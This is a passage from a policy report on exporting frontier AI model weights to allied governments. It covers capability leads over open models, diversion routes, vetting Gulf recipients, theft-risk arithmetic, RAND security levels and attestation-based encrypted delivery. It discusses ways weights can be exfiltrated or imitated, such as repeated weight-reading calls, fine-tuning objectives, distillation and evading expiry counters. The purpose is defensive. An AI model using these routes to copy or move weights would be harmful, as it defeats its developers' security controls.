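| Gap between closed and published models | Transferred at release | Transferred six months later | Transferred twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months ahead | No lead | No lead |
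| 7 months | 7 months ahead | 1 month ahead | No lead |
| 8 months | 8 months ahead | 2 months ahead | No lead |

On these figures, waiting six months removes most of what a thief would gain, and waiting a year removes all of it. This calculation is easy and worth doing, but a supplier should not rely on it alone.

A particular model's lead can differ from the four-month average, and GPT-5's was longer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gives it 150.0 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April with 151.6, more than eight months after GPT-5's release. Epoch's margins of error are wide enough that K2.5 may already have matched GPT-5, which would make the lead just under six months.

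A sudden advance makes the error larger. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open developers had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. A copy delivered after six months would still have been five to eight months ahead of open models. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat this jump.

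The subtraction doesn't work at all for a capability that no published model has. K3 failed to achieve code execution in July, but that didn't show how many months behind it was. The same problem applies to GPT-6 Astra's success against Zero Energy, a harder target than the network K3 usually failed to take over.

The gap may also widen. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A model seven months behind would then manage tasks about a third as long as the frontier model's:

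2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8 times as long for the frontier model

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat that trend, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same seven-month lag would mean a fivefold difference. Open developers might also slow down. Graphistry's researchers suggested to Axios that Z.ai might have illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models by training it on those models' answers. Z.ai did not comment. If they are right, closed developers could widen the gap by preventing such copying.

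There is no comparable measurement for biology, and AISI says its hacking results do not carry over to other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but it did not check whether the answers were right. On a test of expert science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 83, so the difference in book knowledge may be small. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, which the test does not measure. A supplier of a CB-1 model should not assume that the gap in months measured for hacking also applies to weapons.

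An old model can still be worth stealing if it has been fine-tuned on private data. For example, an allied navy might train a two-year-old model on its own sonar recordings. Anyone can download a better general model, but no published model has been trained on those recordings, and a thief might be able to extract some of them from the weights. The supplier and the partner therefore have to assess the fine-tuned version as a new model.

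Finally, the harm can outlast the thief's lead. A thief with a four-month lead can use that time to collect unknown flaws in widely used software, then exploit them a year later.

### Testing the model itself

A supplier can avoid several of these mistakes by testing the version it plans to send against the best published model available that week. Both models should get the same tasks, tools and budget, with their safeguards off. The testers should also fine-tune each model for the harmful task, because a thief with the weights could. They should report results for hacking, biology and chemistry separately and look most closely at the hardest tasks, where an average score is most likely to hide differences between the models.

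The result should fall into one of three classes:

- **No meaningful lead.** The published model does the dangerous tasks about as well. Diversion would hurt the supplier's business but add little public danger.
- **A lead in speed or reliability.** Both models can do the tasks, and the closed one fails less often. The supplier can estimate how long that will last and decide whether the site is secure enough for that period.
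- **A new capability.** The closed model does something seriously dangerous that no published model can do. The supplier should keep the weights until a published model catches up or defenders have dealt with the threat.

GPT-6 Astra belongs in the last class unless a published model can also defeat hardened networks. The supplier should repeat the tests shortly before delivery, because licensing and construction take months, and an open release in that time could raise the baseline enough to make a refused transfer acceptable.

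### Older, smaller and reduced versions

If the current model is too dangerous to share, the supplier can offer an older one. This shortens a thief's lead and gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before a similar capability becomes widely available. The delay has to apply to every update, because a site that receives each new version on release day always holds a current model worth stealing.

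A stolen copy of a smaller model from the current generation can also add little. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 749 points, slightly below the 800 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download. By May 2026, a copy of GPT-5.4 mini would therefore have given an attacker almost nothing new. An ally would have gained just as little, which is a general drawback of sharing old or small models. An ally might still take one to avoid using a Chinese model or to have a company accountable for faults.

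Reducing specific capabilities is more promising because it can remove what a thief wants while keeping what the partner needs. For example, a developer could leave hazardous biology out of the training data with little effect on a hospital authority's use of the model. Training the model to refuse is not enough, since AISI finds that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusals easily. Before relying on missing knowledge as a safeguard, the supplier should confirm that determined fine-tuning does not restore it.

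Hacking ability is harder to remove, because defenders need the same skill and a model without it would also program poorly. A tax office might accept that loss, but a cyber agency would lose the capability it wanted the model for.

The recipient may reasonably object that it is getting an inferior export version. Arms exporters have long sold allies weaker versions of their own equipment, and Nvidia designed slower chips for China to satisfy American export rules. An ally won't like being treated the way China was. It can also object that its attackers may have newer models.

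The supplier's best answer to this objection is to set one waiting period for every site it does not run, American or foreign, and to tell the partner in advance what would shorten it, such as the release of an equally capable open model. While it waits, the partner could use the newest model through hosted access for its unclassified work. The o3 model at Los Alamos was already more than four months old when the laboratory announced it, though installation caused that delay, not policy. If American agencies get the new version at once and only allies have to wait, the objection is correct, and the supplier should justify the difference by the security of the particular site.

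## Judging the recipient and the routes of diversion

Testing the model shows how much harm a diverted copy could do. The chance of diversion depends on who receives the weights, who else can access them, and what the recipient's government may want in a few years.

### Seven ways out

The table lists the main ways weights, or the use of them, can be diverted outside an agreement. The last column covers whether the supplier could have prevented the diversion by keeping the weights on its own machines at home and selling the recipient hosted access.

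| Route | What might reveal it | Would keeping the weights at home have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| A third state steals the file | Unusual outbound traffic, a tip from an intelligence service, or a rival model that behaves suspiciously like the original | Not reliably, because the thief could attack the supplier instead |
| An insider copies it | Access logs or a colleague's report | Yes for the recipient's staff, no for the supplier's own |
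| A contractor or cloud host copies it | An audit of the operator's accounts and maintenance visits | Yes for the recipient's contractors, no for the supplier's own |
| The recipient passes it on deliberately | An informant, or signs that an agency outside the agreement is using the model | Yes for the file, though the recipient could still share its accounts |
| The government or the alliance changes | The news, but too late to recover the file | Yes, because the supplier could close the accounts |
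| Local law compels someone to hand it over | Possibly nothing, if the order is secret | Yes, although the supplier's own government could compel the supplier |
| Authorised users turn to forbidden work or sell access | Usage logs, or more use than the number of staff can explain | Partly, because the supplier could watch the accounts and close them |

Keeping the weights at home protects the supplier well against the recipient and its government, but much less against spies. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter, an American company, and stole sensitive information. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) cites the case when it sets out the argument for strict control of AI exports. Supporters of strict control think such an operation would be even easier on Saudi soil, where the host state has physical access to the building.

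They also worry about seizure, citing Iran's nationalisation of British oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. If the old government already had custody of the weights, the new one may have nothing to seize, because it inherits a working copy and keeps using it.

A country that is not party to the agreement can also have legal power over the company hosting the weights. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) notes that China, like the United States with its CLOUD Act, has data laws that apply abroad. A cloud host with a Chinese parent could therefore receive an order from Beijing about a server in a third country, and might be barred from telling anyone.

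Misuse by authorised users is the hardest route to agree on, because the recipient may consider the work lawful. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. On an air-gapped system, only the recipient's own logs would show such use. Selling access is easier to define. An operator with spare capacity might sell accounts through a reseller, and the buyer would not need the weights file.

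### What to check about a recipient

The guidelines for data centres in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) are a useful starting point for judging a recipient. BIS has since rescinded the rule, so they have no legal force, and it wrote them for companies that wanted large numbers of chips, but most of their questions also apply to an organisation that wants to hold weights.

A company first had to report any stake in it held by an entity headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or by anyone on certain American sanctions lists, along with any loans or similar obligations it owed them. Companies whose shares traded mainly on an allied stock exchange could leave out stakes below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower.

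BIS also looked for ties other than ownership. The company could have no research agreements or joint activities with restricted military or intelligence bodies. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries, and tell the US government about joint ventures with them. These tests suit a commercial operator better than a defence ministry, which is itself a military body and may buy equipment from many countries. If the recipient is a ministry, the supplier needs to know which foreign forces the ministry trains with and what it has promised to share with them.

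The recipient's record on controlled technology is easier to check. BIS asked about past enforcement cases, unauthorised transfers and respect for human rights. A clean record is reassuring only if the organisation has handled something worth diverting, which a new company or agency may not have done.

Counter-intelligence capacity matters because even an honest recipient can be an easy target for spies. Winter-Levy describes advocates of control who argue that the Gulf states' programmes against insider threats lag far behind those of America's Western allies. A supplier can ask whether the host country has caught spies in its own technology companies, and whether its security service would warn a foreign firm about one. When BIS reviews chip exports to the five countries in its November 2026 rule, it considers how effective their export controls are and how well they cooperate on enforcement,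 according to National Law Review (2026).

BIS wanted companies to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country, or for a company on the Entity List. That would exclude every former employee of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. People who had worked for other Chinese companies needed further checks on whether they still had ties or obligations.

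A private supplier cannot do much of this vetting itself. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes. This would help the supplier vet its own engineers, but for staff at a foreign site it would still have to rely on the host government, which may be the party it is worried about.

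Finally, the supplier should find out whether local courts would treat leaked weights as a trade secret, how quickly they would grant an injunction, and whether anyone can enforce a judgment against the state. Strong legal protection can deter a private contractor who has money to lose, but it is less useful against a ministry.

BIS did not apply most of these checks to companies from the favoured allied countries. It relied on where a company was headquartered instead of asking about its ownership and military ties. This saved a lot of work, but it is a poor shortcut for a supplier, because a data-centre company can still be untrustworthy even if its home country is not.

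### The campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Since 2023, American officials have argued over how far to trust the Gulf states with advanced chips. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reports that a five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi will cost more than $30 billion and house Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. It also reports that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, is aiming for more than six gigawatts in the kingdom by 2034. These deals are about chips, but a supplier considering a transfer of weights to the Gulf would be judging the same companies.

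G42 would have trouble meeting several of the criteria. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. He is also its chairman, so a supplier that asked the Emirati state to vet G42's staff would in effect be asking him.

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess Tahnoon. American officials were worried about G42's business in China and scrutinised its chief executive's past association with DarkMatter, a cyber-security firm that US investigators had linked to surveillance. When they raised these concerns with the Emirati leadership, G42 responded by removing its Huawei equipment and tightening its compliance. No AI company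 could have done this kind of assessment alone.

Commerce Department staff were still unconvinced in 2025, according to internal warnings reported by Politico, which Mail.ru's *Politico* summarises in Russian. They advised against relaxing the controls because, they said, the UAE was the main channel in the Middle East through which sensitive American technology leaked. They also said that G42 relied on insecure systems that outsiders could reach and used Huawei equipment and services. The claim about Huawei equipment conflicts with the account that G42 had removed it. A supplier could settle such a question by inspecting the racks, which is a good reason not to decide from reports alone.

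Senior officials went ahead in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into a group of countries with favourable export terms. G42, its cloud division Core42 and Emirati government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. The agencies' approval does not cover their contractors or state-owned corporations (Skadden, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). A ministry could therefore be approved to receive a server when its usual contractor is not.

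The approval is weak evidence that G42's sites are secure. BIS cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran, which shows that Washington values the alliance but doesn't show that G42 could prevent theft. Critics also point out that a Tahnoon-backed company had bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million, though the White House denies any conflict of interest. Other Emirati organisations can apply for the same status, and the law firm Akin Gump says BIS will review their requests within 30 days, whereas the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic.

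**What G42 has promised.** In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says easier access will not make the company careless. He says it will keep its "regulated technology environment", which it designed with advice from the US government and Microsoft after the UAE signed an assurance agreement with Washington. The system covers physical diversion and access over the network. According to Semafor, G42 locks down its data centres and builds them only with Western hardware. It also keeps the computing equipment physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, so that an intruder cannot use one to reach the other.

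These measures could do a lot to stop foreign hackers and dishonest technicians, but they do little to stop G42 or the Emirati state from choosing to misuse what they hold. To prevent that, the supplier would have to rely on the agreement between the two governments and on the joint oversight described in Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026).

In November 2026 the UAE and eight other partners, but not Saudi Arabia, joined the United States in a declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration's text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers software and knowledge as well as goods, so it is broad enough to include model weights, but it mostly states shared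 principles and sets up working groups.

Supporters of wider exports argue that refusal sends customers to China. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that after the United States effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE in late 2023, Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia, facing the same restrictions, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese firms and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The UAE's ambassador to Washington says his country is no longer hedging between the United States and China. The UAE also has large investments in American companies, so it has a lot to lose from a scandal.

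**The case against.** Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports the worry about placing so much computing power in states with "ambivalent ties" to the United States. Other critics object to the terms. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what Washington got in return for the July rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, argue that the administration gave away all its leverage. The Center on Global Energy Policy called the earlier decision to sell the chips a gamble that extra revenue and innovation would outweigh the risk of leaks, and did not claim to know whether they would.

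Competition with China is a good reason to sell chips and hosted access, but a much weaker reason to hand over weights. An Emirati ministry can buy American technology and keep Huawei out without holding the weights. The July rule also shows why chips are safer to share. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. If the approval lapses, Washington can stop further chip shipments, but it could not take back a readable copy of a model.

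To keep their status, the two companies are supposed to become American by 10 April, but it is unclear exactly what that means. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export-control experts had never seen such a clause, and that it might require anything from incorporating in an American state to selling a majority stake. An American parent would give US prosecutors and courts a stronger hold over G42, but it would still be up to the Emirati police to enter the building.

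War is another risk to a Gulf site. In March 2026, strikes damaged two Amazon data-centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that was stored in only one of its zones there (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026). A strike on a site holding weights could leave drives in the rubble, with nobody able to account for them. A supplier should ask who would guard the site immediately after a strike.

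### What the paperwork missed at Megaspeed

American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, helped smuggle restricted chips into China. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays the Financial Times' account of how Megaspeed passed the customer checks. Server makers that bought from Nvidia at scale had to show that their customers had three years of corporate records and were not majority Chinese-owned. In 2023 a businesswoman with Hong Kong residency bought a company that already had a corporate history, the Singapore unit of a Chinese gaming firm's offshore arm, and renamed it Megaspeed.

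Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of hardware in the year to December 2025. When Indonesian police raided another Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026, they found rows of server racks without their GPUs. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips had gone on to China through several countries.

Inspection did not settle the matter either. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce's monitoring picked up suspicious activity in 2024 and that its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. Even so, large shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary continued for eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore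 company*. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission. The authorities have announced no charges against Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

If the allegations are true, the checks failed because they required things that a smuggler could buy. Someone judging a recipient of weights should ask where the company's money and customers come from, and why it needs the model. The check should cover every subsidiary, and the supplier should repeat it when the company changes hands.

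The case also shows why judging a recipient takes more than checking that its government is friendly. Singapore signed the November declaration on protecting AI technology. One day later, Commerce named it among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of chip diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Both decisions can be sensible, because Singapore's security agencies may protect a model very well even if some companies registered there would not.

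Chip smuggling leaves evidence. The racks were empty, and customs data showed what Speedmatrix had imported. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. A smuggler who wants more computing power has to keep moving goods, which gives investigators more chances to detect it. Someone diverting weights needs only one successful copy, which customs officers won't see.

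A thief still needs chips to run stolen weights, so chip controls limit how widely the weights can be used. But they do little to stop a small team of hackers who need only a server or two. Slow enforcement is also a bigger problem with weights than with chips. Two years passed between Commerce's first suspicions of Megaspeed and the criminal investigation becoming public. In that time, a stolen model would lose most of its lead over published ones.

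### The risk across many sites

Even a small risk at each site adds up if a supplier sends the same model to many recipients. Suppose each site has a yearly chance p of losing a copy, and the risks are independent. For n sites over t years, the chance of at least one loss is:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With a 2 per cent yearly chance, ten sites and two years, this gives:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent

The 2 per cent is only an illustration. There is no record of past transfers from which to calculate a real rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

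| Yearly chance at each site | One site, two years | Five sites, two years | Ten sites, two years | Twenty sites, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 4 per cent | 18 per cent | 33 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 40 per cent | 64 per cent | 87 per cent |

To keep the total risk below 5 per cent with ten sites over two years, each site would need a yearly risk of about 0.26 per cent, or one in 390, which is too low for any audit to confirm.

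Real sites are not independent. If they all run the same software, one flaw could let attackers into all of them. In the extreme case where they always fail together, ten sites are no more likely to suffer a loss than one, so the chance of a loss at the 2 per cent rate falls from 33 to 4 per cent. But attackers would have more reason to look for a flaw that opened ten sites, which would raise the yearly risk.

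Nor are sites equally safe. Suppose nine have a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent and the tenth has 15 per cent. The average is just under 2 per cent, and the chance of a loss over two years is:

1 − (0.995^18 × 0.85^2) ≈ 34 per cent

Without the tenth site it would be about 9 per cent. A supplier can't measure these risks precisely, but it can usually tell which site worries it most. Allies that trust each other with their data could also share one well-protected site instead of each having their own.

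Time matters as well. If published models catch up after six months, only a theft in those six months gives the thief a better model than anyone can download. For ten sites at 2 per cent a year, the chance of that is:

1 − 0.98^(10 × 0.5) ≈ 10 per cent

The lower figure holds only if the sites keep the old model, because each new version starts the six months again.

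## Securing the site and locking the weights to approved hardware

A site that holds a copy of the weights needs two kinds of defence. The first protects the weights from foreign spies, criminals and dishonest employees, and the recipient wants it as much as the supplier does. The second stops the recipient itself from copying the weights. This is much harder because the recipient owns the building, employs the guards and can be alone with the machines for as long as it likes. Manufacturers design most security products to stop outsiders, so a supplier has to check whether each one still works against the recipient.

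### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, introduced the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that security specialists still use. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. The report draws on interviews with 31 experts and lists about 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights.

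| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, software that makes copying hard, staff screening |
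| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, no phones near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or purpose-built hardware, armed guards |

At SL3, staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Nevo and colleagues suggest giving at most 50 people direct access, on an isolated network, and allowing at most 20 to make a copy. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The premises are searched for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month.

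SL4 moves the important protections from software into hardware, because an intelligence service probably knows of unpublished software flaws. Every connection to the outside goes through a simple special-purpose device, and nobody can edit the logs. The security team has about 100 people. At SL5 nobody works on the machines alone, and inspectors check each device about once a week for drill holes and replaced cables. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

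In 2024 nobody could reach SL5, and the missing parts might have taken five years to build. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The descriptions of SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements, not guarantees.

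The levels also fit some arrangements better than others. SL3 denies third-party services access to the weights, and SL4 bars third parties from the protected machines. Full custody breaks both rules unless the supplier counts the recipient's staff as its own. A sealed system comes closer to meeting them.

A ministry that receives frontier weights should expect foreign intelligence services to target them, so it should aim for SL4. SL3 would be enough for a model that is only slightly more capable than those anyone can download.

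### How close developers are

Developers don't publish their security levels, so the available figures are estimates by specialists. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart put most frontier developers between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants American developers to be able to reach the top level, but she stressed that the figures were her own. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, also puts developers at roughly SL3. It reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor. The group didn't steal the model's weights, but a foreign site will also have contractors whose access could be misused.

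Anthropic said the security standard it adopted in May 2025 did not cover state attackers who target the company specifically, or "sophisticated" insiders, by which it meant anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The people who run the machines at an on-premises site fit that description. The standard also requires partners that host Anthropic's models to match its controls, including access approval, code review by more than one person, audit logs and penetration tests. A supplier could start with these controls at a foreign site, but would have to add protections against insiders.

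Best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and the SL5 Task Force is trying to close that gap. In March 2026 it published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), which aims for 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as shielded buildings and chips with the right security features. These can't be added at short notice, which matters for a ministry that plans to convert an ordinary server room.

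A government recipient may have better security than the supplier in some respects. Nevo and colleagues want an SL5 site to be protected as well as the most secret American intelligence, and an allied defence ministry may already have rooms that roughly meet that standard. It may also have cleared staff and a counter-intelligence service, which a private company lacks. The ministry is more likely to fall short on the software around the model, since few officials have had to protect a file that dozens of people use all day.

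No official body certifies that a site is secure enough. Mitch and colleagues find that developers' security commitments are voluntary and inconsistent. They outline two certification or authorisation schemes, as well as a law under which government inspectors would test the defences directly. In the meantime, the supplier and the recipient have to agree on who will test the site. For SL3, Nevo and colleagues would give the testing team the system's design, its code and a set of employee credentials so it can test what an insider could do.

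### Slowing the file down

Even a long list of controls can leave a gap that nobody noticed, so it helps to also limit outgoing data, a defence that works however the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

Kimi K3's 1.4-terabyte file, which would cross an ordinary data-centre link in 19 minutes, takes far longer if the site lets out only one megabyte per second:

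1.4 terabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1.4 million seconds ≈ 16 days

The defenders then have about two weeks to notice. A thief can shorten that time by compressing the file or taking only its most useful parts, so Nevo and colleagues advise setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller. The table applies three limits to K3. The monthly limit is the one they propose for a completely isolated SL5 network, and the yearly limit is their example for SL4.

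| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file | File compressed to 60 per cent | One tenth of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 16 days | 10 days | 1.6 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 28 months | 17 months | 3 months |
| 5 per cent of the file per year | 20 years | 12 years | 2 years |

The experts argued heatedly about whether legitimate users could work within such limits. A ministry that mostly needs text probably could. A yearly limit of 5 per cent of K3's size would allow 70 gigabytes, or about 190 megabytes a day. Shared among 1,000 officials, that is about 30,000 words each, more than most would read in a day. The limit would be restrictive if the model produced images or wrote large amounts of code for machines outside the protected area.

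Compression can also help defenders, because ordinary language shrinks much more than weights do. A site that compresses its answers can therefore set a lower limit on outgoing data without cutting off any users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the strongest model answer a weaker model's questions in a few bits, while the weaker model writes the full reply. This is an idea for the most dangerous models, and I would not expect a ministry to accept it for daily work.

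At SL4, hardware must enforce the limit on outbound bandwidth, for example through a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder who controls the software could lift a software limit. Anthropic called its own bandwidth controls preliminary in 2025 and expected them to become tight enough over time. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn where its data was going, which made unusual traffic easier to spot.

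None of this restrains the recipient. It can fit a faster cable, or carry the file out on a drive.

### Delivering weights that only one machine can read

To stop the recipient from copying the file, the supplier can deliver the weights encrypted and give the key only to a machine that will keep it secret. This depends on confidential computing, in which the hardware sets aside a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. It also depends on attestation, a report that the hardware signs to show what it is and which software it has loaded. Delivery then works as follows:

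1. The supplier encrypts the weights at home, keeps the key and sends the encrypted file to the site.
2. The supplier sends the machine a random number. The processor and the GPUs return signed reports that include this number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The supplier checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates. It also compares the firmware and the serving software with the versions it has approved.
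4. The machine has meanwhile created a pair of keys inside its protected area and put the public one in its report. The supplier uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so only this machine can open it.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.
6. The serving software accepts questions and returns answers. It has no command for reading out the weights.
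7. When the permission expires, the software erases the key and stops. To renew it, the two sides repeat the checks.

Parts of this already work in commercial hardware. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that checks a GPU's identity, firmware version and security features before using it. The two then set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU rejects any request sent outside that channel, including requests from the host.

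Attestation can protect the partner too. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that open-source serving software compute a checksum of the weights it has loaded, and that the machine include it in its signed report. The partner could then confirm, without reading the weights, that the model on its premises is the one independent testers examined. This would partly address the Pentagon's worry that a supplier might secretly alter a model before delivery, though it would not help if the testers had missed something.

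The serving software needs to be secured as carefully as the chips. Nevo and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking function that returns one weight at a time would let an engineer extract the whole file by calling it repeatedly. Some fine-tuning tools also leak weights, because a user who can freely choose the training objective can use it to work out the weights. A supplier that builds fine-tuning into a sealed machine therefore has to restrict which objectives the partner can use. Thiergart and colleagues add that current systems cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to steal the weights.

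Even with perfect software, the recipient could imitate the model by training another one on its answers. Earlier figures for K3 put a single user's output at 370 tokens per second, or about 32 million a day. This second model would be worse than the original, but the recipient would own it outright and could get it without breaking any seal.

Another gap in the signed report is that it shows what the machine is, but not where it is or who is using it. If a health ministry lends its sealed server to the security service, the server will still pass every check.

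### When the site has no network

On an air-gapped site, someone has to carry the random number in, the signed report out and the encrypted key back in. This is slow but workable for a first delivery, though problems arise afterwards.

A machine normally loses the contents of its protected memory when it restarts. If every restart needed a new key, a power cut could leave a defence ministry without its model until a courier arrived. The supplier can avoid this by letting the machine store the key in a form that only the same hardware, running the same software, can unlock. Alternatively, it can install a separate key device that approves restarts on site. Both options let the partner restart the model without waiting for a delivery, but they also mean that equipment in the partner's building controls the release of the key.

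Expiry is hard to enforce on a machine with no network because it can't check the date against an outside source. If it relies on an ordinary clock, the host can set the clock back. If it saves its remaining time on a disk, the host can restore an older copy of the disk. The supplier needs a counter in the hardware that only moves forward. A counter that tracks hours of use is simpler to build than a trustworthy calendar, but a partner could then switch the machine off and save its remaining hours for a crisis. The 25-day permission from the earlier example would become 600 hours of use, with no fixed end date. Both sides should know whether they are agreeing to a limit on hours of use or to a fixed end date.

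Isolating a machine also delays the response to newly discovered flaws. If a chip maker finds a flaw in its firmware, a connected machine can fail its next check and lose its key, but an isolated machine keeps running the old firmware until its permission expires. This is a reason to keep permissions short even when the partner is trusted.

### What current chips protect

NVIDIA has built confidential computing into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and *Attestable Audit* lists the newer Rubin generation as capable of it too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server in which the processor encrypts its memory and the hardware encrypts the links to and between the GPUs. The GPUs release the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. According to the paper, this protects the weights all the way from the processor to the GPU's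 memory.

The weights are protected differently at each stage. *CloakLM* explains that they are unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model runs, because the chip reads them for every token and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. The GPU controls which programs can read that memory, so an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system should not be able to read the weights. This protection depends on nobody gaining physical access to the chip.

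The loss of speed is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, cites an overhead of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. According to the survey, older designs tried harder to resist someone with physical access, while current ones give up some of that resistance for speed. That tradeoff was reasonable for cloud computing, where the chip makers work with cloud operators who guard the buildings. In an on-premises deployment, the partner guarding the building is also the party that might steal the weights.

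In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wanted confidential computing at SL4, but only with protection against physical attack, which GPUs did not then have. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still listed this protection as missing. They also noted that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the server's main processor to isolate its memory and check its code, so a weakness in another company's processor can undo NVIDIA's protection. They want accelerators that stay secure even if an attacker controls the rest of the server, and they advise developers to start talking to chip makers now because such features take years to develop.

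Because Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, it can inspect each machine and record the identity of its chips before delivery. With the connected version, Google has to trust the hardware the customer bought, though it can check on the machine over the network. The platform offers confidential computing, but Sambi does not explain how Google protects Gemini's weights from a customer who opens the case. The product shows that Google accepts this risk for customers such as NATO, but it does not prove that the protection works.

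### What researchers broke in 2025

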